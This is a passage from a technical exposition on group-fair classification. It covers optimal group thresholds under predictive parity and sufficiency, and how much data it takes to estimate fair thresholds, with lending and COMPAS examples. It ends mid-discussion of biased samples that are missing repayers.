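*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the best rule under predictive parity by first fixing the repayment rate that accepted applicants must have in every group, say 70 percent. This also fixes the average profit per loan, so if that profit is positive, the lender should make as many loans as possible in each group at that repayment rate.

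In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, the lender starts with the applicants most likely to repay and works down until the average repayment probability of those approved falls to 70 percent, which gives an ordinary threshold. But in a group with a base rate of 80 percent, lending to everyone gives an average that is too high. To bring it down to 70 percent while losing as few loans as possible, the lender must refuse the people most likely to repay, so the threshold becomes an upper limit.

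Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a condition under which every optimal rule is a set of group thresholds. The condition is that, when the ordinary cost-based threshold is applied to every group, the people accepted in each group repay at a rate at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. This always holds when no base rate exceeds the ordinary threshold, because people above the threshold repay at a higher rate than the threshold. The condition therefore tends to hold for lenders for whom defaults are expensive, since their threshold is high.

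The worked example meets the condition, because with a threshold of 1/2 the accepted applicants repay at rates of 75 percent in the majority and 65 percent in the minority, both above the highest base rate of 50 percent. The best thresholds under predictive parity are 0.452 for the majority and 0.652 for the minority, which give a repayment rate of 72.6 percent in both groups. Demographic parity moved each threshold in the opposite direction. Under predictive parity, the lender accepts 55 percent of the majority and 18 percent of the minority, so the demographic disparity grows from 12.5 points to 36.

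Baumann and colleagues simulated a population in which the condition fails. A bank earns 7 on each loan that is repaid and loses 3 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.3. The large group has 20,000 people and a base rate of about 0.4, and the small group has 2,000 people and a base rate of 0.6. With a single threshold of 0.3, accepted applicants repay at a rate of 51 percent in the large group and 63 percent in the small group. Under predictive parity, the best rule accepts people in the large group above 0.37 and people in the small group *below* 0.84, which makes both repayment rates 56 percent.

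The bank refuses the small group's safest borrowers because there are few of them. If it accepted everyone in the small group instead, it would have to raise the large group's threshold to about 0.44 to match the 60 percent repayment rate. Based on the simulation's distributions, it would then refuse about 2,400 more people in the large group and lose roughly 2,500 in expected profit. Refusing the 250 or so safest people in the small group loses only about 1,500. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, ordinary thresholds of 0.44 and 0.08 were best even though the condition still failed, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

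Zeng and colleagues prove that no threshold rule is optimal if the accepted members of one group repay less often than the other group does as a whole, and the first group is a large enough share of the population. The proof also assumes that some people fall in a range just above the ordinary threshold. In the bank simulation, their bound guarantees this result only when the large group exceeds about 99.6 percent of the population, but threshold rules are already suboptimal at 91 percent. They advise a decision maker whose data fail the condition for threshold rules to be optimal to choose a different fairness criterion.

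Predictive parity can also have surprising effects when ordinary thresholds remain optimal. Baumann and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data and assumed that releasing someone who reoffends is ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. The best single threshold was a risk of 0.15. Under predictive parity, the best thresholds were 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for non-white defendants, so a court would detain almost every non-white defendant. If the non-white group were much smaller, the best rule would release its highest-risk members.

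### Equal repayment rates among the accepted and the refused

A stricter criterion, called sufficiency, also requires the share of refused applicants who would have repaid to be the same in every group. In the worked example, equal repayment rates among accepted applicants require a minority threshold 0.2 above the majority's, but equal rates among refused applicants require identical thresholds, so no pair of thresholds meets both requirements.

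*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is the usual situation. If a score is calibrated within each group and reasonably spread out, group thresholds can equalize either rate but generally not both. If the scores vary less, equalizing even one may be impossible. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.6 and everyone in the other scores 0.4, accepted applicants will repay at rates of 60 and 40 percent under any rule.

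Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give an exact method for finding the most accurate rule that meets both requirements. It needs only group membership and a score that takes finitely many values and is calibrated within each group. It works as follows:

1. For each group and each acceptance rate, find the highest possible repayment rate among the accepted, and the matching lowest rate among the refused. A threshold achieves both, with a coin toss for people exactly at the threshold.
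2. Find the other pairs of rates that the group can reach. Mixing the threshold rule with a lottery that accepts the same number of people moves both rates toward the group's base rate.
3. Keep the pairs that both groups can reach, and search along the edge of that set for the pair with the lowest error.

On most of that edge, only one group can use its threshold rule. The other group needs the lottery, so the lender refuses some of its members while accepting others with lower scores. Baumann and colleagues had already proved, for continuous scores, that sufficiency causes this kind of unfairness in every group but one.

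In the worked example, the optimal rule accepts minority applicants who score above 0.58. For majority applicants, it applies a threshold of 0.475 four times out of five, and otherwise accepts them with 52.5 percent probability, whatever their score. In each group, 69 percent of accepted applicants repay, and 29 percent of refused applicants would have repaid.

| Requirement | Majority applicants accepted | Minority applicants accepted | Error |
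|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 25.75% |
| Demographic parity or equal opportunity | above 0.521 | above 0.417 | 25.96% |
| Predictive parity | above 0.452 | above 0.652 | 26.51% |
| Equalized odds | above 0.687, and half of those from 0.278 to 0.687 | above 0.419 | 29.28% |
| Sufficiency | 90.5% of those above 0.475, 10.5% of those below | above 0.580 | 29.95% |

Benger and Ligett tested the method on FICO scores for white and Black borrowers. The most accurate rule without a fairness requirement was right in 88.19 percent of cases. Among the people it accepted, 91 percent of white borrowers and 79 percent of Black borrowers repaid. Among those it refused, 20 percent of white borrowers and 13 percent of Black borrowers would have repaid. The rule that met sufficiency was right in 86.76 percent of cases, or about 14 more mistakes per 1,000 people. Under this rule, 91 percent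 of accepted borrowers in both groups repaid, but the share of refused people who would have repaid rose to 23 percent in both, higher than either group's rate before. The rule for white borrowers included a lottery.

Accuracy fell less, from 81.90 to 81.67 percent, on California census data, where the task was to predict whether a person's income exceeds a fixed level and the groups were men and women. The two requirements held to within half a percentage point on average. For this dataset, the researchers had to train a model and calibrate its scores themselves. They point out that each additional group makes it less likely that there is a pair of rates every group can achieve.

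Canetti and colleagues propose postponing some decisions instead. With two thresholds per group, the lender accepts people above the upper one, refuses people below the lower one, and passes the rest to another process, such as a human reviewer. The lender can choose the thresholds to satisfy sufficiency among the people who get an immediate decision. If it uses a different, partly random method to choose whom to pass on, it can also equalize the true and false positive rates among them. But this guarantees nothing about the people passed on, and the impossibility results for unequal base rates still apply to the process as a whole.

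### When the score has lost information

The optimality result concerns thresholds on η. A lender with a score that is only close to η can still do well, as Hardt and colleagues prove for equalized odds and equal opportunity. Take the repayers in one group and compare the share who exceed some threshold on the score with the share who exceed it on η. Let d be the largest such difference over all thresholds, both groups, and both repayers and defaulters. Then, for losses between 0 and 1,

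loss of the best fair rule using the score ≤ loss of the best fair rule using η + 2√2 × d.

If d is 0.02, the score adds at most 5.7 percentage points of error. This is a loose guarantee, since equal opportunity itself adds only 0.21 points in the worked example. To guarantee that the score adds at most one point, d would have to be below 0.0036. A good score for the majority does not make up for a poor one for the minority, because d is the worst of the four cases.

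If a score is calibrated within each group but far from η, group thresholds are still the best rule based only on the score and the group for meeting demographic parity or equal opportunity. This is because the score equals the probability of a positive label given those two inputs. The best rule overall may need information that the score leaves out.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this loss is severe. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 90 percent of people, so 450 of the 500 repayers are in group 1 and 450 of the 500 defaulters are in group 0. One other feature, x, matches the outcome for 80 percent of people, regardless of group. When group and x disagree, group is more often correct. The most accurate yes-or-no rule therefore accepts everyone in group 1 and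 nobody in group 0, and is wrong for 100 people.

Now the lender tries to make these decisions satisfy equalized odds without retraining the model. It knows only each person's group, so it can only accept the same share of each group at random, which makes it wrong for 500 people. A rule that accepts everyone with x = 1 would also satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, and would be wrong for only 200 people.

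Thresholds on η would have found this rule:

| | x = 1 | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| η in group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| η in group 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 accept exactly the people with x = 1. The failure comes from reducing η to a yes or no before considering fairness. A model trained with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, fails the same way because it learns only the decision, not the probability.

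Even a model that predicts probabilities can fail if its form is too simple. Suppose it can use only one feature, and that feature is group membership, so it gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, but no threshold can separate two members of the same group.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers must build fairness into the training of the model and then correct any remaining disparity by post-processing. They prove that finding the best fair classifier this way is computationally intractable in general, so they propose a weaker, more tractable version of equalized odds. Their example is artificial, and only experiments can show how much information models lose on real data.

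### When the objective itself favors worse choices

Favier and Calders study decision makers who want to maximize a performance measure minus the gap between two groups on a fairness measure. They ask when the best rule has to "cherry-pick", that is, accept one person but refuse another from the same group who is more likely to have the positive outcome.

For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, there is always an optimal rule that does not cherry-pick. The same is true for versions of these criteria that compare only people who share a legitimate characteristic. The earlier optimality results assumed a fixed penalty for each kind of mistake, but this one holds for any performance measure that never falls when the rule gets more positives and more negatives right. Cherry-picking is unnecessary for the same reason that group thresholds are optimal, which is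 that a lender can swap accepted applicants for more promising refused ones from the same group without changing the gap.

The argument fails when every such swap also improves the fairness measure. This happens with accuracy and with precision, the share of accepted people who repay. If the two groups must have equal accuracy, improving decisions in the group with higher accuracy makes the rule less fair.

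Suppose the majority is the one in the worked example, where the best possible accuracy is 75 percent. A small group has 100 members, 50 with η = 0.9 and 50 with η = 0.1, so the lender could expect to classify 90 of them correctly. To equalize accuracy, it must classify only 75 correctly. If the lender just wants the highest overall accuracy under this constraint, it can accept all 50 of the likely repayers and about 19 of the others, chosen at random. This is a threshold rule with random selection at η = 0.1.

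But suppose the lender wants to maximize the geometric mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, a common measure when one outcome is rare. The best rule then has both rates at 75 percent in both groups. To reach these rates in the small group, a rule must cherry-pick, refusing about 9 of the 50 likely repayers and accepting about 9 of the 50 likely defaulters.

Favier and Calders consider any fairness measure that rises strictly with performance and is not the same for all the best rules. They prove that for each such measure, there is some way of dividing the population into two groups and some performance measure for which every optimal rule cherry-picks. The theorem does not show that this happens for most populations or for the usual performance measures, and they leave open how often it happens in practice.

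They recommend training a model to give well-calibrated scores and then setting a threshold for each group. A model trained to satisfy a fairness measure may rank some people below less promising members of their own group, and thresholds on its scores would then look fair within each group without being so. Woodworth and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, but the two positions are easier to reconcile if the model can use all the relevant features. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a model that predicts probabilities from both x and the group leads to the best fair rule with no fairness requirement in training, but a calibrated model restricted to one feature does not.

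## How much data does it take to estimate the thresholds?

A lender that knows η can calculate both thresholds exactly. A lender with only data on past customers has to estimate η for each applicant and the parameter t that sets the thresholds. Small errors in η matter only near a threshold. If the minority threshold is 0.417, estimating η as 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes nothing, but estimating it as 0.40 instead of 0.44 turns a loan into a refusal. An error in t moves both thresholds, so the lender makes the wrong decision about everyone whose η falls between the correct threshold for their group and the one it uses.

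η depends on every feature in the file, so estimating it takes more data with each feature added. The thresholds are only two numbers, and how well a lender can estimate them depends mainly on how many records it has from the smaller group.

### What 1,000 records can show

In the two-group example, a single threshold leaves a gap of 12.5 percentage points between the acceptance rates, and the fair rule closes it by accepting 47.9 percent of each group. Suppose the lender has 1,000 representative records, 800 from the majority and 200 from the minority, and knows the exact η for each. It raises t until the acceptance rates in the sample are equal.

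The acceptance rates in the population will still differ, because the sample is a random draw. When 47.9 percent of a group lie above a threshold, the share above it in a sample of n members has a standard error of √(0.479 × 0.521/n). That is 3.5 points for the 200 minority records and 1.8 points for the 800 majority records. The two errors are independent, so the gap between the population acceptance rates has a standard error of √(3.5² + 1.8²), or about 4 points. This gap will exceed 5 points in about one sample out of five. The lender can't see it in its own file, because it chose the thresholds to make the gap there zero.

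| Majority records | Minority records | Standard error of the remaining gap, demographic parity (points) | Chance that this gap exceeds 5 points | Standard error of the remaining gap, equal opportunity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 3.9 | 21% | 5.4 |
| 800 | 50 | 7.3 | 49% | 10.2 |
| 1,600 | 200 | 3.7 | 18% | 5.2 |
| 800 | 400 | 3.1 | 10% | 4.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.2 | 11% | 4.2 |
| 3,200 | 800 | 2.0 | 1% | 2.7 |

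With 50 minority records, the standard error is more than half the 12.5-point gap the lender set out to remove. In about one sample in twelve, the tuned thresholds leave a gap wider than the original, in either direction. Adding 800 majority records barely reduces the standard error, while adding 200 minority records cuts it by more than a fifth.

Thresholds for equal opportunity are harder to estimate because the minority's 200 records contain only about 80 people who would repay, and the majority's 800 contain about 400. The estimated gap in true positive rates has a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with a gap of 14.1 points under the single threshold.

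These figures are optimistic, because a real lender has to learn η from the same records. If it trains a model on 800 of its 1,000 records and tunes the thresholds on the other 200, only 40 of those 200 come from the minority, and the standard error for demographic parity rises to 8.8 points. Using more records to tune the thresholds leaves fewer for learning η.

Errors of this size harm fairness more than accuracy. With 1,000 records and known η, the standard error is about 0.026 for the minority's threshold and about 0.007 for the majority's. The ideal fair rule makes 0.21 more mistakes per 100 decisions than the single threshold, and the estimated fair rule makes 0.23 more on average.

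A lender with a fixed model can tune thresholds for demographic parity on applicants whose outcomes it never learned, including those it refused, because acceptance rates don't depend on who repaid. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a formal version of this for models that predict a number instead of a yes or no. Its bound on the remaining unfairness depends only on the number of records without outcomes and holds regardless of the original model's quality. Tuning thresholds for equal opportunity requires the lender to know, or at least estimate, who would have repaid.

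### The best that any method can do

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, work out how quickly the best possible method approaches the fair rule as records accumulate. They first need a measure of how far a rule falls short. Extra error alone won't do, since a lender that ignored fairness would make fewer errors than the fair rule and appear to beat it. So they add a charge for disparity:

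excess = (error of the rule − error of the fair rule) + t × (disparity of the rule − permitted disparity).

Here t is the same weight on the gap as in the derivation of the thresholds. In the worked example, the single threshold's error rate is 0.21 points lower than the fair rule's, but at t = 1/30 the penalty for its 12.5-point gap is 0.42 points, so its excess is 0.21 points. Thresholds tuned on 1,000 records with known η have an average excess of 0.02 points.

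The theorem is a minimax lower bound. It takes a class of populations and shows that, for any method, there is some population in the class on which the average excess is at least

C × [n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ))].

The first term comes from estimating η and the second from estimating the thresholds. The symbols mean:

- n is the number of records, both groups together.
- d is the number of features.
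- β is the smoothness of η. When β is 1, the difference between two people's probabilities is at most proportional to the distance between their features. A larger β means that η bends more gently, so nearby records are a better guide.
- γ describes how thinly people are spread around the thresholds. The share of people whose η lies within a small distance ε of their threshold is roughly proportional to ε^γ. In the worked example γ is 1, and a larger γ means fewer people close to the threshold.
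- C is a constant that does not change with n.

Both terms follow from the same reasoning. If the lender's estimate is off by ε, it decides wrongly only about people within about ε of their threshold. Their share is about ε^γ, and each wrong decision adds a loss of at most about ε, so the total loss is about ε^(γ+1).

The smallest achievable ε for η is about n^(−β/(2β+d)), a long-known result in statistics. Raising this to the power γ+1 gives the first term. To estimate the thresholds, the lender looks for the t at which the measured disparity falls to the permitted level. The measured disparity has a sampling error of about n^(−1/2), however many features there are, and moving t by ε changes the disparity by about ε^γ. The lender can't distinguish between values of t whose disparities differ by less than the sampling error, so ε^γ is about n^(−1/2), and ε is about n^(−1/(2γ)). Raising this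 to the power γ+1 gives the second term.

A flat disparity curve makes the threshold hard to find. If few people have probabilities near the threshold, moving it changes few decisions and barely changes the measured disparity. With 10,000 records, the sampling error is about 0.01. Ignoring constants, a lender can then locate t to within 0.01 when γ is 1, but only to within 0.32 when γ is 4. Zeng and colleagues prove the second term by constructing two populations so alike that no method can reliably tell them apart from n records, although their best thresholds differ. When the curve is flat, the error in t does little harm to fairness, because many values of t leave nearly the same disparity, but it lowers accuracy.

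The threshold term is larger than the η term when γ > 1 + d/(2β). The table compares the terms in four cases.

| Features d | Smoothness β | Spread γ | Term for η | Term for the thresholds | Records needed to halve the larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1) | 2.8 times as many |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | n^(−0.33) | n^(−1) | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | n^(−0.17) | n^(−1) | 64 times as many |
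| 4 | 1 | 4 | n^(−0.83) | n^(−0.63) | 3 times as many |

The threshold term always shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), but the η term can shrink far more slowly when there are many features. The theorem assumes that γβ is at most d, so the threshold term can be larger only if β is below d/2. In that case, η is not very smooth relative to the number of features, but few people are near a threshold, and both terms shrink fairly quickly.

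Because n counts everyone, group imbalance enters the formula only through the constant C, which includes the group shares. Its effect is explicit in the general limit that Zeng and colleagues prove for their own method, where the group with the less accurate estimate of η determines the error.

### When there is no threshold to estimate

The second term disappears in three situations. In the first, the ordinary threshold of 1/2 already keeps the disparity within the limit, so the lender has nothing to tune. In the second, many people have a true probability of exactly 1/2, and the lender can meet the limit by choosing how many of them to accept. It again has nothing to tune, since that choice doesn't affect accuracy. In the third, many people share some other probability, and the disparity jumps past the permitted level when the threshold crosses that probability, which makes the right t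 easy to find.

But a lender has to know that it is in one of these situations. Suppose it tolerates a gap of up to 10 points, and the true gap under a single threshold is 12.5 points. With 800 majority and 200 minority records, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so in about one sample in four the lender will measure a gap below 10 points and keep the single threshold.

### A method that reaches the limit

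Zeng and colleagues also propose a four-step method, FairBayes-DDP+. Its excess shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound, so no method can improve on its worst-case excess by more than a constant factor.

1. Estimate η separately for each group. For each applicant, fit a smooth curve to the outcomes of people in the same group, giving more weight to those with similar features.
2. Calculate the disparity in the sample for each value of t, using the formulas for the two thresholds and the groups' shares of the sample. Take the smallest t at which the disparity falls below the permitted level.
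3. Repeat the search with the permitted level raised slightly and then lowered slightly. If t hardly moves in one of these searches, the disparity curve has a jump there, and the method uses the t from that search.
4. Treat everyone whose estimated η is within a small distance of the threshold as being exactly at it, and accept a random share of them if that is what the limit requires.

The last step is necessary because the estimates for people with identical true probabilities scatter slightly around the true value, so a strict cut-off would treat these people differently by accident. A wider margin makes a violation of the limit less likely but slows the gain in accuracy. With a suitable margin, the method exceeds the permitted disparity by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, with any probability below 1 that the user chooses.

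The researchers tested the method on a simulated population with two equally large groups and two features, in which η was 0.2 higher in one group for people with the same features. A single threshold would accept about 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. The best rule under demographic parity has thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each sample size. The third column of the table is calculated from sampling error alone, as above for the 1,000 records.

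| Records | Average remaining gap (points) | Gap expected from sampling error alone (points) | Average excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 6,400 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 12,800 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The simple calculation predicts the remaining gap quite well, even though the method had to estimate both η and the thresholds. But the conditions were favorable. The groups were equal in size, there were only two features, and the method used another 1,000 records to choose how wide a neighborhood to average over, so it used more data than the smallest sample sizes suggest.

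### How small a gap can a lender promise?

With 12,800 simulated records and a permitted disparity of 10 points, the average gap was 10.0 points with a standard deviation of 1.3. A rule whose average gap equals the limit exceeds it in about half of all samples. A regulated lender may want a stronger guarantee, such as a 95 percent chance that the gap is within the limit.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study rules that keep this promise for any population. Their key quantity is a measurement error, which is a sum of one term per group, each proportional to 1/√(the number of relevant records in that group). For equal opportunity, the relevant records are those of people who repaid. They prove that if the limit is smaller than roughly this measurement error, then any method that keeps the promise has some populations on which its excess error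 does not shrink toward zero.

In the worked example, a lender with 1,000 records and known η that aims for a gap of zero has only about an 80 percent chance of being within 5 points. To reach 95 percent, it needs about 2,400 records, 480 of them from the minority. With fewer, it can reach 95 percent only by moving toward rules that are fair whatever the data, such as accepting everyone, and these don't become more accurate with more records. Hou and Zhang did not try to find the smallest constants for their theory. For 80 minority repayers, their formula gives a measurement error above 20, although a gap can't exceed 1. Their result is useful for seeing how the required limit changes with the number of records, but not for deciding how many to collect.

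Hou and Zhang also argue that the measure Zeng and colleagues use may understate how hard fair classification is. The worked example supports this. Thresholds tuned on 1,000 records miss parity by a standard error of 4 points, yet their average excess is only 0.02 points, because when the thresholds allow too much disparity, the measure offsets that error against the resulting gain in accuracy. Hou and Zhang count only rules that meet the limit. The leading part of their bound is t multiplied by the measurement error, which here would be about 1/30 × 4, or 0.13 points, about six times as much.

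*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) counts only the smaller group's records when calculating how many an auditor needs to measure demographic disparity, and halving the tolerated error takes four times as many. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) gives a limit on the remaining disparity proportional to 1/(group share × √N), where N is the total number of records. By this formula, halving a group's share quadruples the total records needed for the same guarantee. The sampling calculation suggests only about twice as many, so the formula is probably too pessimistic.

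### Why extra majority records may not help

These results all concern the thresholds, but the smaller group's records can also limit how well a lender learns η. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove this for two kinds of imbalance. They assume a single feature between 0 and 1, probabilities that change gradually with it, and a test population drawn equally from the two groups despite the unbalanced training records.

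In one version, the two "groups" are the two outcomes. For every learning method, there is a population for which the error exceeds the best possible error by at least

1/(600 × n_min^(1/3)),

where n_min is the number of records of the rarer outcome. The number of common-outcome records doesn't appear at all. Even a lender with unlimited records of repaid loans, who knows exactly how common each income is among repayers, must still work out whether each income is more common among repayers or defaulters. That depends on the few defaults it has recorded. Halving the bound takes eight times as many of them.

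The formula's constant is too small to give a useful estimate of the excess error. With 200 records of the rarer outcome, the formula guarantees an excess error of only 0.03 points. It is more useful for showing that the excess error depends on the number of records of the rarer outcome.

The other version is closer to group fairness. It has a majority and a minority with different distributions of the feature, and assumes that people with the same feature have the same η in both groups. Majority records then help to the extent that the groups overlap. If τ is the overlap, from 0 for groups with no feature values in common to 1 for identical distributions, the bound falls with the cube root of

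(2 − τ) × n_min + τ × n_maj.

With 800 majority and 200 minority records, this count is 400 when there is no overlap, 700 when the overlap is one half, and 1,000 when the distributions are identical. If every majority applicant earns less than every minority applicant, the majority's repayments are little help in predicting the minority's. The theorem assumes that η is the same function in both groups, so it doesn't cover the harder case in which income predicts repayment differently in each group. In that case, even complete overlap may not help much.

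Chatterji and colleagues show that a crude method reaches the same rate. It discards majority records at random until the groups are equal, divides the feature's range into intervals, and predicts whichever outcome is more common in each. So in the worst case with little overlap, using the discarded records could improve on this method by at most a constant factor. The η term of Zeng and colleagues also gives the rate n^(−1/3) for one feature, β = 1, and no assumption about how many people are near the threshold (γ = 0), but their n counts all records, while Chatterji and colleagues count only minority records.

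These theorems are about accuracy on an evenly mixed population, with no fairness requirement, so they don't describe the error in a group-specific threshold. They are also worst-case results for methods that assume only that probabilities change gradually. A method that makes stronger assumptions, such as that income has the same effect on repayment in both groups, can learn more from majority records if those assumptions are right.

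An experiment with photographs gave similar results. The researchers trained neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, and tested them on equal numbers of each. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes reduced it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. The imbalance in this experiment was between outcomes, not between groups of people.

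The rarity of an outcome doesn't by itself prevent learning. Aghbalou, Sabourin and Portier (2024), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, prove that methods that give more weight to the rare outcome can approach the best rule for balanced accuracy even as that outcome's share of the records shrinks toward zero. They don't consider groups, some of which may also be small. If 2 percent of 100,000 transactions are fraudulent in every group, a group with 5 percent of the transactions has only 100 frauds. If the true positive rate for that group is 73 percent, an estimate from those 100 frauds has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points.

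### When the model learns fairness from the same records

Tuning two thresholds on held-out records carries less risk of overfitting than in-processing methods, which use the training records to adjust thousands of parameters until the groups' predictions match. That match may not hold for new records, just as a model that memorizes training outcomes may predict new ones poorly. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this fairness overfitting and measure it as the disparity on new data minus the disparity on the training data.

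Their limit on this difference for demographic parity has two main ingredients. One is the mutual information between the trained model and its training records, which measures how much the model reveals about the features and groups in them. A rule with a single adjustable number reveals very little, and a large neural network may reveal a lot. The other ingredient is

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For 200 minority and 800 majority records, the sum is 0.0062. For 500 of each, it is 0.0040, about a third lower. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome, which in the worked example is the 80 minority members who would repay.

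Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with several fairness methods and found overfitting in all of them, particularly with small samples. Some of the methods overfit twice as much as ordinary training. The researchers then balanced each training batch so that half of its records came from each group. The table shows the disparity between men and women on new data.

| Fairness method | 250 records, ordinary batches | 250 records, balanced batches | 2,500 records, ordinary batches | 2,500 records, balanced batches |
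|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the difference in average predictions | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Penalty on statistical dependence between prediction and sex | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover, a penalty on information shared by prediction and sex | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing the data helped every method, but by very different amounts. Giving the Prejudice Remover ten times as many records didn't reduce its disparity at all, so a shortage of data can't have been its main problem. A network can also reduce disparity by giving everyone similar scores, so low disparity is good only if the network remains accurate.

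### How to divide a fixed number of records

A lender that can afford to follow up 1,000 loans may be able to choose how many come from each group. For tuning thresholds under demographic parity, an even split is better by the calculation above, with a standard error of 3.2 points compared with 3.9 for a split of 800 and 200. The lender must then use the groups' true population shares in the threshold formulas, since its sample no longer reflects them.

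The best split for training a model can be different. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a designer who must use the same linear model for two groups and wants a particular balance between their prediction errors. The fairness measure is the difference between the groups' average squared errors, and there are no thresholds. The best allocation depends on what the designer already knows:

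- If it knows how the features are distributed in each group, for instance because it has every applicant's details but few repayment records, it should collect more records from the group that counts for more in its objective and whose outcomes and features vary more. This resembles a rule for surveys that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934.
- If it doesn't know the distributions, it makes an additional error that grows with the difference between the groups in how features predict outcomes. When that difference is large, it should collect similar numbers from each group, even if one group matters more to it.

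Limited data also affect the groups unequally. Fallah and colleagues show that estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the designer's overall objective gets only slightly worse. The designer then gets a different compromise between the groups than the one it chose. The gap between the achieved and intended errors shrinks with the inverse square roots of both group sizes, for every compromise on the frontier at once. The same kinds of error occur in an extension to logistic regression, which predicts probabilities.

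### If someone supplied the true probabilities

The remaining option is to avoid estimating η. Sometimes people can judge probabilities directly, for example when many annotators label the same item and the share who say yes serves as a soft label. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) studies how well one can estimate the fair rule's thresholds, error and disparity from soft labels and group membership, without features.

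Soft labels are especially useful for equal opportunity. Each person counts as a fraction η of a repayer, so all 200 minority records contribute to the estimate of the true positive rate, instead of only the 80 who repaid. In the worked example, this reduces the standard error of the remaining gap from 5.4 to 3.4 points.

The thresholds still take data to estimate. For demographic parity with a fixed price t, Sharma and colleagues prove that a group's threshold is within ε of the correct value with probability 1 − δ if the number of records is more than

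t²/(2ε²p⁴) × ln(4/δ),

where p is the group's share of the population, plus some weaker conditions. For the minority in the worked example, with ε = 0.02 and a 95 percent probability, this is about 3,800 records. The corresponding formula for equal opportunity uses the share of the population who belong to the group and would repay, here 8 percent, and gives about 56,000. Halving a group's share multiplies the requirement for demographic parity by sixteen if t stays the same, or by four if the distance between the group's threshold and 1/2 stays the same.

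These numbers are sufficient but far from necessary. With t fixed, the only unknown in the demographic parity thresholds is the group's share of the population. Estimating the minority's share from a sample of 1,000 gives its threshold a standard error of about 0.005, and a lender could take the share from a census instead.

When the lender also has to choose t by setting the measured disparity to zero, the standard error of the minority's threshold is 0.026, five times as large, even if the lender knows the true η for all 1,000 people. Sharma and colleagues find t by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie, using the estimated disparity to decide which half to keep. They note that their guarantees apply only to values of t fixed in advance, and they leave a proof for the search to future work.

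## What goes wrong when the sample does not represent the population?

A lender that knows η and has 1,000 representative records can estimate the minority's threshold with a standard error of about 0.026, and 100,000 records would cut this to 0.0026. But more records bring the estimate closer to the true threshold only if they are a random sample of the population. If the lender's file systematically lacks some kinds of people, the estimate settles on a wrong value, and adding records from the same source shrinks the standard error without correcting the bias.

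A mismatch between the sample and the population is hard to detect from the dataset alone, because the held-out records usually share it. In synthetic experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor always looked calibrated for the affected group when its calibration was checked against the same biased labels.

### What missing repayers do to the score

Suppose the lender's file contains every minority applicant who defaulted but only a random share r of those who repaid, perhaps because the lender deleted many of their paid-off accounts. The majority's records are complete.

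Take 100 minority applicants with the same features and the same true probability η. Of these, 100η repay and 100(1 − η) default. The file keeps 100rη of the repayers and all of the defaulters, so the share of repayers among the remaining records is

η̃ = rη / (rη + 1 − η).

A model that learns perfectly from this file gives these applicants a score of η̃ instead of η. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, since keeping only a fraction r of repayers multiplies the odds of repayment by r. With r = 1/2, an applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying has odds of 4 to 1. In the file the odds are 2 to 1, so the model's score is 0.67.

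In the two-group example, the correct thresholds under demographic parity are 0.521 for the majority and 0.417 for the minority. On the distorted score, the minority's threshold should be 0.263, because a minority applicant with a true probability of 0.417 receives that score. If the lender applies 0.417 to the distorted score, it requires a true probability of 0.588 and accepts 26 percent of the minority instead of 48 percent. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates is then 21 points, wider than the 12.5 points that a single threshold on η would leave.

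This error raises the minority's effective threshold by 0.171, which is more than six times the standard error from 1,000 records. It does not shrink as the lender collects more records.

If the lender knows r, the repair is easy. It can convert each threshold s into rs/(rs + 1 − s), or convert each score back into a true probability with

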